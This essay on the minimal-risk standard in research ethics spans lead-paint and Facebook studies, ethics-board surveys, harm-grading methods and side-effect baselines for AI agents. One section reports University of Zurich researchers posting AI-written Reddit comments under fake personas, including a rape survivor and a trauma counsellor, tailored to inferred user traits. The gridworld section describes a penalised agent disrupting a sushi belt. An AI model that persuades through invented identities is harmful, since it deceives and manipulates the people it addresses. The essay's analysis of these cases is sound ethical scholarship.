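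The Maryland Court of Appeals' *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001) describes the researchers' plan to study five groups of 25 houses. Three groups contained lead, and the researchers randomly assigned each of those houses to repairs costing up to $1,650, up to $3,500, or $6,000 to $7,000. The fourth group had already had its lead paint fully treated, and the fifth consisted of modern houses presumed to have none. Over two years, the researchers would measure lead in the dust and in the blood of young children living there. They helped landlords get public money for the repairs and encouraged them to rent to families with small children.

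Ericka Grimes had lived in one of the houses since birth. In March 1993, when she was nine months old, the researchers took dust samples and found "hot spots" of lead. Her blood lead was in the normal range in April, at less than 9 micrograms per decilitre, but had reached 32 by September. The researchers told her mother about the hot spots in December. They had stated in the consent form that the repairs would not remove all the lead, but had not made clear that they expected to judge the repairs partly by the lead in Ericka's blood.

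High lead levels were endemic among children in the city's low-income housing, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Under the relative standard, a board could compare a partly repaired house with the unrepaired one next door and classify the study as minimal risk. It could even excuse the nine-month delay, because an ordinary tenant on the same street would have had no dust test. Under the uniform standard, the board would use a healthy child in a safe home as the reference, so two years of swallowing lead dust would exceed minimal risk. Binik's standard gives the same result, because health is part of a child's flourishing.

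The uniform standard doesn't settle the case alone, because a board must first decide which risks the study added. Ericka Grimes was already living in her house, so a board could treat the lead as background and count only the blood tests, which might well be minimal risk under any standard. This reasoning is much weaker for Myron Higgins, the other child in the lawsuit. His family moved into a vacant house in 1994 after the landlord had partly repaired it for the study, and nobody can say where they would otherwise have lived. Calling the lead background doesn't excuse the delay under either standard, because once the researchers had the dust results, they denied Ericka's mother the chance to act on them by staying silent.

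The university's ethics board worried instead about the children in the modern houses. In a 1992 letter, it questioned whether researchers could take blood from these children, who stood to gain nothing, and suggested rewording the consent forms so that the children appeared to benefit. Apart from the blood draws, the study put these children in the least danger. The court criticised the board for helping the researchers get around rules meant to protect children.

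The trial court had ruled that the researchers owed the children no duty of care. The Maryland Court of Appeals reversed this in August 2001, holding that such research normally creates a duty, and sent both cases back. The judges wrote that researchers should not entice healthy children into "living in, or remaining in" housing that may contain lead in order to measure the contamination of their blood, and that no parent's consent could make this acceptable. The word "remaining" covers a child like Ericka Grimes, whose home was dangerous before the researchers arrived.

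## Why ordinary risk should count as acceptable

Lead dust was an everyday risk in Baltimore's poorer neighborhoods, but that didn't make it acceptable. The risks healthy children face in safe homes are a better reference, though choosing them still doesn't explain why any daily risk should count as acceptable. Parents let a child cross a busy road to get to school, but that doesn't mean a researcher may expose the child to an equal risk to benefit someone else's health.

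### Swapping one risk for another

*In Loco Parentis* (Freedman, Fuks and Weijer, 1993) compares ethics boards to parents because a board can reject studies that are too dangerous for a child. The paper argues that the limit should be set at the level of risk in daily life, partly because research risks replace daily ones.

Besides outlasting the visit, as Binik objects, a study's risks can add to everyday risks instead of replacing them. Wendler's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, describes a participant who drives to a clinic for a study and puts off a trip to the mall until afterwards. The participant still makes both trips and may run twice the usual risk of a crash.

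The replacement argument also leaves out what the child gives up. Parents accept the risk of the school bus because the child gets an education. A child who spends an afternoon having blood taken instead of playing outside may be at least as safe as usual, but gets no exercise and sees no friends. So the argument shows at most that a study doesn't make the child's day more dangerous. Binik still accepts it for procedures whose risks end when the procedure does.

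### Whether people accept daily risks

Freedman and his colleagues had a further reason. They thought society judges the risks of daily life acceptable and doesn't merely put up with them.

Wendler doubts that people make any such judgement. He argues in the encyclopedia entry that we treat very unlikely harms as if they were impossible because we couldn't get through the day otherwise. This is partly an error, since people tend to overlook dangers that are familiar or that they feel they control. It is also partly sensible, because worrying about every kerb would do a person more harm than good. But a pedestrian who ignores traffic risk to avoid worry hasn't agreed to run the same risk for a stranger's benefit. Daily risks also aren't always slight. Wendler points out that if researchers conduct enough minimal-risk studies, a few participants will eventually die and many more will be permanently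 disabled.

One could instead ask people what risks they accept. Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies* describes a survey in which 1,658 US adults each read about one of four hypothetical studies on children. About 85 percent said it can be appropriate to expose children to risk for the benefit of others. About 91 percent approved of blood draws, and about 69 percent approved of bone marrow biopsies. Respondents were less willing to enrol their own children.

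These answers don't support a limit at the level of daily life. Bone marrow biopsies aren't part of a healthy child's daily life, so a board that followed majority opinion would allow more risk than the daily-life standard does. Respondents' reluctance to enrol their own children also suggests that some were accepting a risk on other families' behalf. If the limit depends on what people accept, those people should probably be the ones who might bear the risk.

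### Safety and a life worth living

Binik agrees with Wendler that people are bad at estimating risk. Psychologists have found that we overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones and expect misfortune to happen to other people. Wendler concludes that our relaxed attitude to daily risk can't justify anything. But Binik thinks people decide which activities are worth doing and pay attention to risks accordingly, rather than mainly trying to keep risk low.

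One argument for accepting daily risks is that they are part of a reasonable trade between safety and the kind of life a community wants to live. A parent deciding whether to take a child to the grocery store thinks about whether the family needs food, not about crash statistics. Binik doubts that most families would stay at home if they learned that they had badly underestimated the danger. When someone avoids buses, lifts and crowded streets out of fear, we regard it as a disorder and suggest treatment.

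Binik doesn't cite any study of how families react to crash statistics, and people do sometimes change their habits when they learn about a danger. For decades, people drove without seat belts and thought little of it. But Binik accepts that strong enough evidence can show that an activity is no longer worth its risk, and suggests comparing against daily activities as people properly carry them out, so the relevant risk of a car journey is the risk with a seat belt on.

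One objection is that people accept daily risks because they themselves benefit. A child climbs a tree for fun, and a research procedure may offer nothing comparable. Binik replies that children also go along on a parent's work errands, which don't benefit them. This example is weak because the child may depend on the parent's job and may have nobody else to stay with. Recycling is a better example. Children sometimes cut themselves sorting bottles and cans, and recycling mainly benefits people in the future. Communities still encourage it because they value a cleaner environment.

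This argument gives a reason for accepting risk on behalf of others, which the replacement argument doesn't. It also makes the justification depend partly on the activity's value. Binik counts medical research among the causes worth some risk, but the argument wouldn't justify a pointless study, even one no more dangerous than recycling.

In the survey, 61 percent of respondents said that researchers could expose children to somewhat higher risks for a greater benefit, such as a possible cure for cancer. Under Binik's stricter proposal, a cure for cancer would be an excellent reason to do a study within the risks of daily life, but would not justify exceeding them when the children in the study gain nothing.

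### Check-ups, charity and chores

Other ethicists compare the risks of research with those of a narrower part of life. Binik judges their proposals by three tests. A risk limit must work for children of every age (generality), fit common moral beliefs about how to treat children (fidelity), and rest on good reasons for setting it at that level (defensibility).

Some commentators, including David Resnik, would use only healthy children's routine examinations as the standard for acceptable risk. This gives a board a fairly definite list of procedures, but Binik thinks it is not defensible. Doctors examine a child to find problems they can treat, so the possible benefit to that child justifies the risk. Research without such a benefit needs a different justification. Wendler notes that the standard would also rule out more research procedures as check-ups become safer, even if those procedures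 are no more dangerous than before.

Różyńska (2025), in *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation*, raises a similar objection to the European Union's rules on clinical trials, which came into force in January 2022. If a trial offers a child no benefit, its risk must be minimal "in comparison with the standard treatment" of the child's condition. This could mean that the trial must be about as risky as the treatment, much less risky or only slightly more risky. On all three readings, a more dangerous treatment would permit more dangerous research. But patients accept a treatment's side effects because the treatment may help them, and a child in such a trial has no prospect of benefit to make up for the risk.

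Różyńska proposes dropping the comparison with ordinary life. A trial would be minimal risk if the chance of moderate or serious harm were at most very low and researchers had adequately reduced the chance of slight, temporary harm. Regulators would publish examples of procedures that qualify. This avoids having to explain why ordinary life matters, but a board must still decide what "very low" means. Różyńska deliberately leaves this open because the risk depends on the trial and its participants. The examples would help with familiar procedures, but much less with new ones.

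Wendler proposes comparing research with charitable activities that society considers suitable for children, such as planting crops or visiting the sick. Research and charity both expose children to some risk for the sake of strangers, and neither is certain to help. The proposal passes the test of fidelity, since most people want children to learn to help others. Binik objects that it leaves out other valuable activities, such as visiting religious ceremonies to promote tolerance, and that it doesn't cover babies. The housing charity Habitat for Humanity, for example, excludes children under five and doesn't allow anyone under 16 on a construction site. A limit based on charity work would give no basis for research on infants, who also need safe medicines.

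Ackerman's family-life standard would allow the risks of ordinary chores, such as a cut from washing the dishes. Parents can also make a child sit for hours in an emergency room while a doctor sets a sibling's broken bone. These examples show that we already let parents sometimes put other people's interests ahead of a child's. But the family-life standard, like the charity standard, doesn't cover babies, because parents don't teach them moral lessons.

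Binik's own standard covers babies, because even a baby may get a bump or a bruise in a pushchair. It can include them only because it doesn't require the child to be helping anyone. This makes it broader than Wendler's charity standard, but it matches research less closely, because research is meant to benefit somebody else.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In June 2014, the journal *PNAS* published a study of Facebook users' emotions by Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University when the experiment took place. A month later, the journal's editor, Verma, warned readers in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

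For a week in January 2012, researchers changed what 689,003 people saw in Facebook's News Feed, which shows a selection of friends' posts. One experiment hid some posts containing positive words, and a parallel one hid some containing negative words. Each time a user loaded the page, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Users could still see the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

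The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. But the researchers wrote that even the smallest effect was "not negligible" at Facebook's scale, because in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

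No ethics board decided whether Facebook's emotional contagion experiment posed only minimal risk. Cornell's board found that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the federal rules. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although none of them had agreed to this experiment. In the textbook *Bit by Bit*, "Emotional Contagion" describes the study as lacking both consent and meaningful outside oversight.

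*The Facebook study and the Common Rule* quotes one critic who said the danger to somebody already depressed was remote but real, and that the people affected could have included teenagers. Kramer replied that the actual impact had been the minimum needed to detect it statistically. This is some reassurance about the average user, but a small average effect can hide a serious effect on a few people, and nobody had checked for one.

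Some ethicists thought the outrage was misplaced. Relias Media's *Special Report* describes a July 2014 response to the critics, led by the ethicist Michelle Meyer. Meyer had already suggested that a review board could plausibly have classified the study as minimal risk, because Facebook constantly alters what its users see and the experiment was no riskier than using the site on any other day.

Replacement fits this case quite well. Users would have seen a filtered News Feed anyway, and the experiment changed how it was filtered for a week. If the two feeds were equally safe, the experiment added no risk. But Facebook usually chose posts that it expected users to find relevant, while the experimenters hid posts because of their emotional content. For a depressed user, losing up to 90 percent of friends' cheerful posts might be riskier than ordinary use of Facebook.

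Social acceptance is a weaker defence. Facebook controlled the News Feed, so it also controlled what counted as ordinary there. If routine manipulation sets the limit on acceptable risk, a company can raise the limit by manipulating people more often. Most users may also not have known that the site was filtering their friends' posts, in which case they could hardly have accepted it. An ethicist interviewed for *Practical Benefits, Challenges, and Recommendations on Social Media Recruitment* said that if the risks of social media count as risks of everyday life because they are so widespread, almost any study that uses social media becomes minimal risk.

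In October 2014, Facebook announced changes to its research practices in response to what Meyer called public outrage (*Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, 2014). Some people were outraged to learn afterwards that the experiment had happened. Comparing its risks with those of an ordinary News Feed doesn't address this complaint, since a person can object to being an unwitting research subject even if the research did no harm.

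### AI-written comments on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum, told its members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Over about four months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members, to learn how persuasive such comments were in real arguments.

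Some accounts claimed personal experience that no AI system could have. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers had a second AI system guess the reader's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, then tailored the argument to fit. In a preliminary report, they said the AI comments had changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

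Unlike Facebook's experiment, this study had gone to an ethics committee. The committee called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply with the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its members about the experiment only after it was over. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the kind of argument the committee had reviewed to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

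When the moderators complained, the university at first replied that the study had produced important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers argued that anyone could already use AI to persuade people online, and that malicious users could do so on a large scale. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

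The members of this forum had a rule against undisclosed AI comments, which is much better evidence of what they accepted than how often they met such comments. People on Reddit do meet liars, and by 2025 they were probably meeting undisclosed AI comments too, but these can be common without being acceptable, like bullying in a school. The replacement argument also fails, because the AI comments appeared alongside human replies, so members met these deceptions in addition to any they would have met anyway.

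Binik's argument gives the researchers a stronger defence. Finding out how well AI can manipulate people is useful, and a community might reasonably accept some risk to learn it. The members of Change My View already accepted the risk that strangers would change their minds, because they valued honest argument. But false stories about rape and counselling undermine the honesty that made the risk worth taking. The researchers could have asked the moderators first, or recruited volunteers to argue with AI on a separate forum, though volunteers who expected AI might have been harder to persuade.

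### Which reasons apply to AI systems

Accepting ordinary risk from an AI system is well justified when the system takes over a risky task from people, because its risk replaces theirs. Suppose an engineer deletes 200 old virtual machines a year and picks the wrong one once in every 1,000 deletions. About once every five years, the company loses a machine it needed. An AI agent that makes this mistake once in every 2,000 deletions could take over the job and halve the loss.

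But the agent is cheap, so the company starts using it for 4,000 deletions a year. It now loses two machines a year, ten times as many as before, although the agent is twice as reliable as the engineer. The company can justify only 200 of those deletions as replacing work that somebody would have done anyway. The other 3,800 may well be worth their risk, but the company needs to show what it gains from them.

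Even the original 200 may not be a pure replacement. If the engineer spends the time saved on other work that can destroy data, the company keeps the risk of human error and adds the risk of agent error, much as the participant in the medical study drove to both the clinic and the mall. An agent's mistakes can also cause harm after its task ends. If it deletes a backup today, the loss may not matter until someone else makes a mistake next month.

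Social acceptance is the weakest argument for AI, as it was for Facebook. People may keep using a program that sometimes loses their files because their employer requires it, or because they haven't noticed the losses. The program's maker would then be using its own failures as evidence that failure is normal. Rules that people have chosen for themselves, like Change My View's ban, are stronger evidence, and so is a customer's informed decision to accept a risk.

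A customer's decision to accept more risk doesn't settle what an agent may do to other people. If a customer lets an agent reorganise a shared server, the customer benefits, but a colleague whose files are stored there may not. Różyńska's objection applies here because a risk that someone accepts for their own benefit isn't a suitable limit on what others must bear. The minimal-risk standard was designed for people who bear a risk without benefiting, so it suits the colleague better than the customer, who may reasonably choose to accept more.

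Binik's argument applies most widely because it can cover new activities as well as old ones. A community could accept some side effects from an AI system that searches for new medicines, even though no human has done the same work. It would have much less reason to accept an equal risk from a system that writes spam. Binik's point about precautions also applies to AI. An agent that deletes machines should be compared with an engineer who checks the names and keeps backups, because that is the proper way to do the job.

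The argument doesn't determine how much risk a given amount of usefulness can justify. Binik thinks that statistics should inform this judgement but not be its main guide, since a parent can't decide whether a child should recycle just from knowing that the chance of a cut is 1 in 1,000. A parent can decide without a number, but a designer who has to choose λ, the weight on side effects, needs at least a rough idea of how large ordinary risks are.

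## Putting numbers on ordinary risk

The US rules of 1981 required ethics boards to compare the risks of research with those of daily life but gave no figures for everyday risks. In 2005 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published one of the first attempts to measure these risks for children, by Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and their colleagues at the National Institutes of Health.

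### A child's day in figures

Weiss (2005) reported in the Washington Post article *Medical Studies and the Average American Kid* that the data were hard to find. Emanuel's team got some from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and some from sports organisations. Much of the rest came from individual researchers who had spent years counting accidents in obscure activities. The team chose the glucose tolerance test, a check for diabetes, as its routine medical test, and eventually found a doctor who had tracked injuries from 14,000 tests but had not published the results. For psychological stress, they found a researcher with data on 6,000 children.

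Car travel was the main cause of death, and playgrounds and sport were the main causes of injury. The team estimated a child's daily risk of an injury needing a hospital visit at up to 1 in 250. For young people aged 15 to 19, the daily risk of dying in an accident was as high as 1 in 100,000.

The words "as high as" matter because these figures can only describe unusually dangerous days. If every day carried a 1 in 250 risk of a hospital visit for an injury, the average child would make about three such visits every two years. If every day carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of accidental death, about 1 in 55 teenagers would die in an accident between their fifteenth and twentieth birthdays, far more than actually do. A board that took these figures for typical days would set its limit much too high.

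Emanuel and his colleagues suggested that one alternative to simply allowing more risk was for boards to compare research only with risks that people treat as negligible, such as those of walking to work, and to leave out those of football. Their figures could therefore support either looser decisions or a stricter standard, which fits Binik's doubt that a number can determine what is acceptable.

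### What board chairs called minimal risk

In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues had already tested how well boards judged such risks without figures. Between May and August 2002, they telephoned 188 chairs of US boards that review research on children, 84 percent of those eligible, and asked them to rate eight procedures, some in several versions, carried out on 11-year-olds purely for research. They didn't read out the definition of minimal risk, because they expected experienced chairs to know it.

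| Procedure in a healthy 11-year-old | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw (10 ml) | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Weekly blood draws for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| Electromyography (recording the electrical activity of muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
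| One antibiotic dose with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 5% | 23% | 65% |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |
| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% |

The remaining chairs didn't know. The National Academies committee relied on the same survey for its finding that chairs were more lenient about lumbar punctures in ill children.

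The single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs rated as minimal risk. The last column matters most to researchers, because a board can't approve a procedure in that category on its own unless the procedure may benefit the child. About a quarter of chairs would have turned down an allergy skin test, while two-thirds would have allowed it.

Some of the ratings conflict with evidence about the procedures. Half the chairs wouldn't call an unsedated MRI scan minimal risk, but *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* concluded that it is, and that only sedation or an injected contrast agent raises the risk above minimal. Shah and colleagues also criticise the 70 percent who rated allergy skin testing above minimal risk, because Shah and colleagues consider the test routine. That depends on what "routine" means, since many children have the test but it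 isn't part of a healthy child's check-up.

About 62 percent of chairs said they relied on the federal definition "a great deal". They were more likely than chairs who used it little or not at all to put blood draws, electromyography and the sex survey in a higher risk category. If daily life is more dangerous than people suppose, applying the definition accurately should have made these chairs more lenient. They were probably comparing the procedures with a childhood they imagined to be safer than it is.

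The survey is limited because the chairs answered alone, about hypothetical studies, and couldn't consult the colleague on their board who knew most about the procedure. A full board might have reached a different decision.

### A 1 in 100,000 chance of death

Shah and colleagues treat the chairs' view of the antibiotic as a clear misjudgement. They estimate that one car trip across town in rush hour carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for a child, the same as the antibiotic dose. By that estimate, 59 percent of chairs would have blocked a study that was no more dangerous than the car trip.

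Their figure for the drive is implausibly high. A child driven across town twice every school day makes about 360 trips a year. At 1 death per 100,000 trips, roughly 1 in 280 such children would die on the road each year. In 2010, Wendler, who had worked on the survey, and two other researchers used a much lower figure of about 0.2 deaths per 100,000 for a "riskier car trip" by an adolescent or adult. By that measure, the antibiotic is five times as dangerous as the drive.

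| Ordinary risk used as the reference | Deaths per 100,000 | The antibiotic dose, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour car trip, 2004 estimate | 1 | Equal |
| Dangerous day for a 15- to 19-year-old, 2005 estimate | Up to 1 | Equal at the top of the range |
| Riskier car trip, 2010 estimate | 0.2 | Five times as high |

The majority of chairs may therefore have been right that the dose is riskier than a car trip, whatever their reasons. Whether five times a tiny risk is a "minor increase" is a separate question. Anyone who sets a limit from published rates can catch errors like the one in the 2004 estimate by multiplying the rate per event by the number of events in a year and comparing the result with the number of people actually harmed.

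### Disagreement since the survey

Some procedures are now classed as less risky than they used to be. In 2002, about four-fifths of chairs rated a lumbar puncture as more than a minor increase over minimal risk. Donna Snyder, writing for Inside Precision Medicine, counts one lumbar puncture as only a minor increase, along with one dose of an experimental drug if enough is known about its safety.

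There is less evidence that boards have become more systematic. *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule* reports that Lidz, who studied meetings at the ten medical centres with the most federal health research funding, found that 57 percent of reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits. *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 148 chairs and vice-chairs, and 91 percent thought their board did an excellent or very good job of weighing risks and benefits. But 38 percent didn't describe their board as "very prepared" to analyse the risks, and 77 percent said a standardised process would help with early trials in neurology. These trials are harder to judge than a blood test, so the survey can't show whether ratings of simple procedures have converged since 2002.

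Dissatisfaction extends beyond the US. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, published in June 2026, 89 percent of ethics committee members said that new guidelines could improve committees' decisions. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, from December 2025, describes continuing controversy among researchers over a question raised by the SUPPORT trial, whether a trial that randomly assigns patients to one of two standard treatments is minimal risk.

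Better accident data would help with some of these disagreements, but it can't settle disputes about which risks a study adds or help a board compare harms of very different kinds.

### Bruises, deaths and distress

Suppose a board wants to measure the harm of two procedures on one scale: the antibiotic, which carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and a blood test that always leaves a bruise. It needs an exchange rate between deaths and bruises. If a death is as bad as 10,000 bruises, the antibiotic's expected harm is a tenth of a bruise, so the blood test is worse. If a death is as bad as 10 million bruises, the antibiotic's expected harm is 100 bruises, so the antibiotic is worse. With the probabilities fixed, the ranking depends entirely on the exchange rate, and boards have not agreed on one.

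Distress is even harder to measure. In *"Minimal risk" poses ethical issues to IRB, investigators*, the physician John Lantos says that no one really knows how stressful it is for children to answer questions about sex, drugs or school performance. Most review boards accept a needle prick, but they disagree about a study that then tests the blood for genes linked to diabetes, because a child might learn something unwelcome.

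Privacy losses are easier to count, but a count of leaks doesn't measure the damage they do. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, Schmit, Ferdinand and colleagues (2024) questioned US ethics-review staff about studies that link people's records from several databases. Of the 13 who completed all three rounds of questions, 10 agreed that the risk of a leak from a hacked computer was no greater than in "ordinary life in the modern digital society", given how often breaches are in the news. Only 8 agreed that a study using identifiable records was therefore minimal risk, and 3 disagreed.

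They divided further over studies that use sensitive data, such as HIV and mental health records. Of the 11 who answered, 6 thought such a study exceeded minimal risk and 2 thought it didn't. A hacker may be no more likely to steal one kind of record than another, but an employer who learns of an HIV infection can do far more harm than one who learns of a broken arm. A board can learn something from news reports about how likely a breach is, but almost nothing about how serious the harm would be.

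The software that Schmit and colleagues were developing scores how much identifying information it reveals to the staff who match the records, and stops them when they reach a set limit. In earlier experiments, the matches could become less accurate when the privacy setting was too strict. The score measures exposure, not harm, but the researchers can use it to see how much accuracy they lose with each further cut in exposure.

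### The eggshell participant

When people are uncertain about harm, they are tempted to plan for the worst case and judge a study by its "eggshell participant", a phrase the National Research Council took from Michelle Meyer.

Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose 2 percent of students would have a 5 percent chance of needing counselling after a survey about violence, and the rest a 0.1 percent chance. The average risk is:

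0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

A board that assigns the fragile students' 5 percent to everyone overestimates the average risk 25-fold. It should still consider more than the average, because half of the expected harm falls on one student in fifty. If the researchers can identify those students in advance, they can offer them support or exclude them, and the board can judge the remaining risk for each group instead of banning the survey and losing its findings.

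Lantos describes a real case in which a theatre group toured high schools with a play about a pupil who brings his father's gun to school and a child who is shot. A researcher wanted to evaluate the play, but the board rejected the study because the scene might traumatise some pupils. The group went on performing it. The board had counted this risk against the study although the pupils faced it anyway, so its decision only prevented anyone from finding out whether the play upset them.

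As a remedy, the National Research Council proposes using evidence from a growing number of studies in which researchers asked participants how taking part had affected them. It suggests that few boards know of this work. It also calls for research into suitable ways to combine the probability of harm with its seriousness.

### Comparing harms within grades

*Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, 2010) proposed a method that avoids having to decide how many bruises are as bad as one death. A committee sorts harms into grades of seriousness, based on such things as how much they hurt, how long they last, what they stop a person doing and how far the person can adapt. It then compares probabilities only within a grade. The scale began with five grades and grew to seven after 43 specialists discussed it.

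The method has four steps:

1. List the harms that the procedure might cause.
2. Assign each harm to a grade.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare that probability with the probability of an equally serious harm in an acceptable everyday activity.

Rid and colleagues tried this on an allergy skin test and a liver biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of the liver with a needle. The table gives some of their estimates, in cases per 100,000. The figures for both procedures are for average adults.

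| Grade | Everyday comparison | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise: 100,000 | Brief pain: 100,000 | Brief pain: 100,000 |
| Small | A cold, on a given day: 22,000 | Mild allergic reaction: 11–30 | Anxiety: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Broken or dislocated bone in a surfing contest: 70 | Asthma symptoms or low blood pressure: 2–5 | Bleeding that needs a transfusion: 160–733 |
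| Significant | Torn knee ligament at sports practice: 8 | Reaction that needs a breathing tube: 2–5 | Bleeding that needs surgery or a similar procedure: 67 |
| Major | Lost finger in a day of service work: 0.008 | None listed | None listed |
| Severe | Paraplegia from a day's skiing: 0.03 | None listed | None listed |
| Catastrophic | Death on a riskier car trip: 0.2 | About 0 (one known case) | 0–40 |

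The allergy test doesn't exceed the everyday figure in any grade, so it counts as minimal risk. The liver biopsy exceeds it in several. The allergy test result supports the 23 percent of chairs who called that test minimal risk, although they were rating it for children.

The method mainly helps by showing people what they disagree about. Two members who give different verdicts on the allergy test can find out whether they differ over how bad an asthma attack is or how often the test causes one, and they can look up the frequency. Rid and colleagues propose that specialist committees publish default ratings for common procedures, so that each board only has to check whether local conditions change them. They cite evidence that some US boards had as little as eight minutes for a new study, which is too little time to rate its risks from scratch.

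The everyday column combines a surfing contest, a day's skiing and a car trip, so it describes a more dangerous day than almost anyone has. Rid and colleagues chose these activities as an illustration, and their method works with any comparison a regulator prefers, but somebody still has to choose one. Researchers who deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines haven't agreed on an approach either. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, from March 2026, presents benchmarking against everyday activities alongside two rival approaches, consulting the community and having no fixed threshold.

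Comparing harms one at a time can also hide how many there are. The biopsy has five harms in the "significant" grade. The most likely, at 67 per 100,000, is about eight times the everyday figure, but the five together come to between 98 and 152 per 100,000, or 12 to 19 times that figure. A procedure with many harms, each just under the limit, could pass even though it was clearly more dangerous than the activity it was compared with. A committee should add up the risks of the harms within each grade before making the comparison.

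The gravest harms are also the hardest to measure. Rid and colleagues rate evidence as strong when it rests on more than 1,000 observations, but that is far too few for rare deaths. As a rule of thumb, if a harm hasn't occurred in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A drug that has killed none of 500 adults could still kill about 1 in 170, so the chairs had good reason to be wary of the drug "found safe in 500 adults". Showing that a drug is as safe as the riskier car trip would take about 1.5 million doses without a death.

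### What an AI developer would need

A developer who wanted to hold a software agent to ordinary risk would need the same materials, starting with a list of named harms. "Misbehaviour" is too broad, because it can cover both deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database. Rid and colleagues offer little help with grading how serious each harm is. Most of the damage an agent does is economic or social, and they give no examples of such harm because its seriousness depends so much on the circumstances.

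Each harm then needs a reference rate, such as how often competent engineers cause it. To calculate that rate, the developer must count the engineers' successes as well as their accidents. A company that knows about every database it lost, but has no record of how many deletions went well, can't do this. The choice of unit matters too, because a rate per task hides the extra harm from an agent that does many more tasks than an engineer.

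The developer also needs a rule for combining the harms. Suppose the records look like this:

| Harm | Engineers, per 10,000 tasks | Agent, per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| File unavailable for less than an hour | 40 | 60 |
| A day's work lost for good | 5 | 2 |
| Customer records lost for good | 0.1 | None in 20,000 tasks |

If the agent has to match the engineers in every row, it fails on the first, although most users would gladly accept 20 more brief interruptions to avoid losing three days' work. An exchange rate is better for the first two rows. The agent does less harm overall if a lost day is at least seven times as bad as a brief interruption, and users could agree that it is without settling on an exact ratio.

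The third row should have its own limit, so that a reduction in minor harms cannot offset lost customer records. The agent's record of 20,000 tasks without a loss is also weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be 1.5 per 10,000, or 15 times the engineers' rate. The developer would need about 300,000 clean tasks to show that the agent is as safe as the engineers, much as makers of self-driving cars need a very large number of miles to show a low rate of fatal crashes. Reliable backups would help sooner, because deleting customer records would then usually cause an interruption rather than a permanent loss.

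## Choosing what an AI system's effects are compared with

A company with good records can compare a software agent with the engineers who did the job before. Most designers of impact measures have tried to avoid needing such records, or a list of harms, by comparing the world after the AI system acts with a baseline. The obvious baseline encourages bad behaviour, and so do the two alternatives researchers have tried.

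### The world as it was at the start

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the designer switches the agent on. This works in a room where nothing moves except the robot. In most places, other things change too, and an agent that is penalized for every departure from the starting state has an incentive to prevent those changes.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested penalties for departures from the starting state in a gridworld, a toy environment in which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 means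 taking the dish off the belt. When the researchers added the penalty, using the two measures of change that worked best in their other tests, the score fell to 0. The agent took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state.

An ethics board wouldn't blame researchers for a patient's illness that got worse on its own. A baseline for AI needs the same subtraction.

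### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To define this precisely, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the futures it expects if the signal gets through and if it is blocked. In the sushi test, the customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. Krakovna and colleagues used a simpler comparison, in which the agent is present but never acts, and their penalised agents did almost perfectly on the sushi test.

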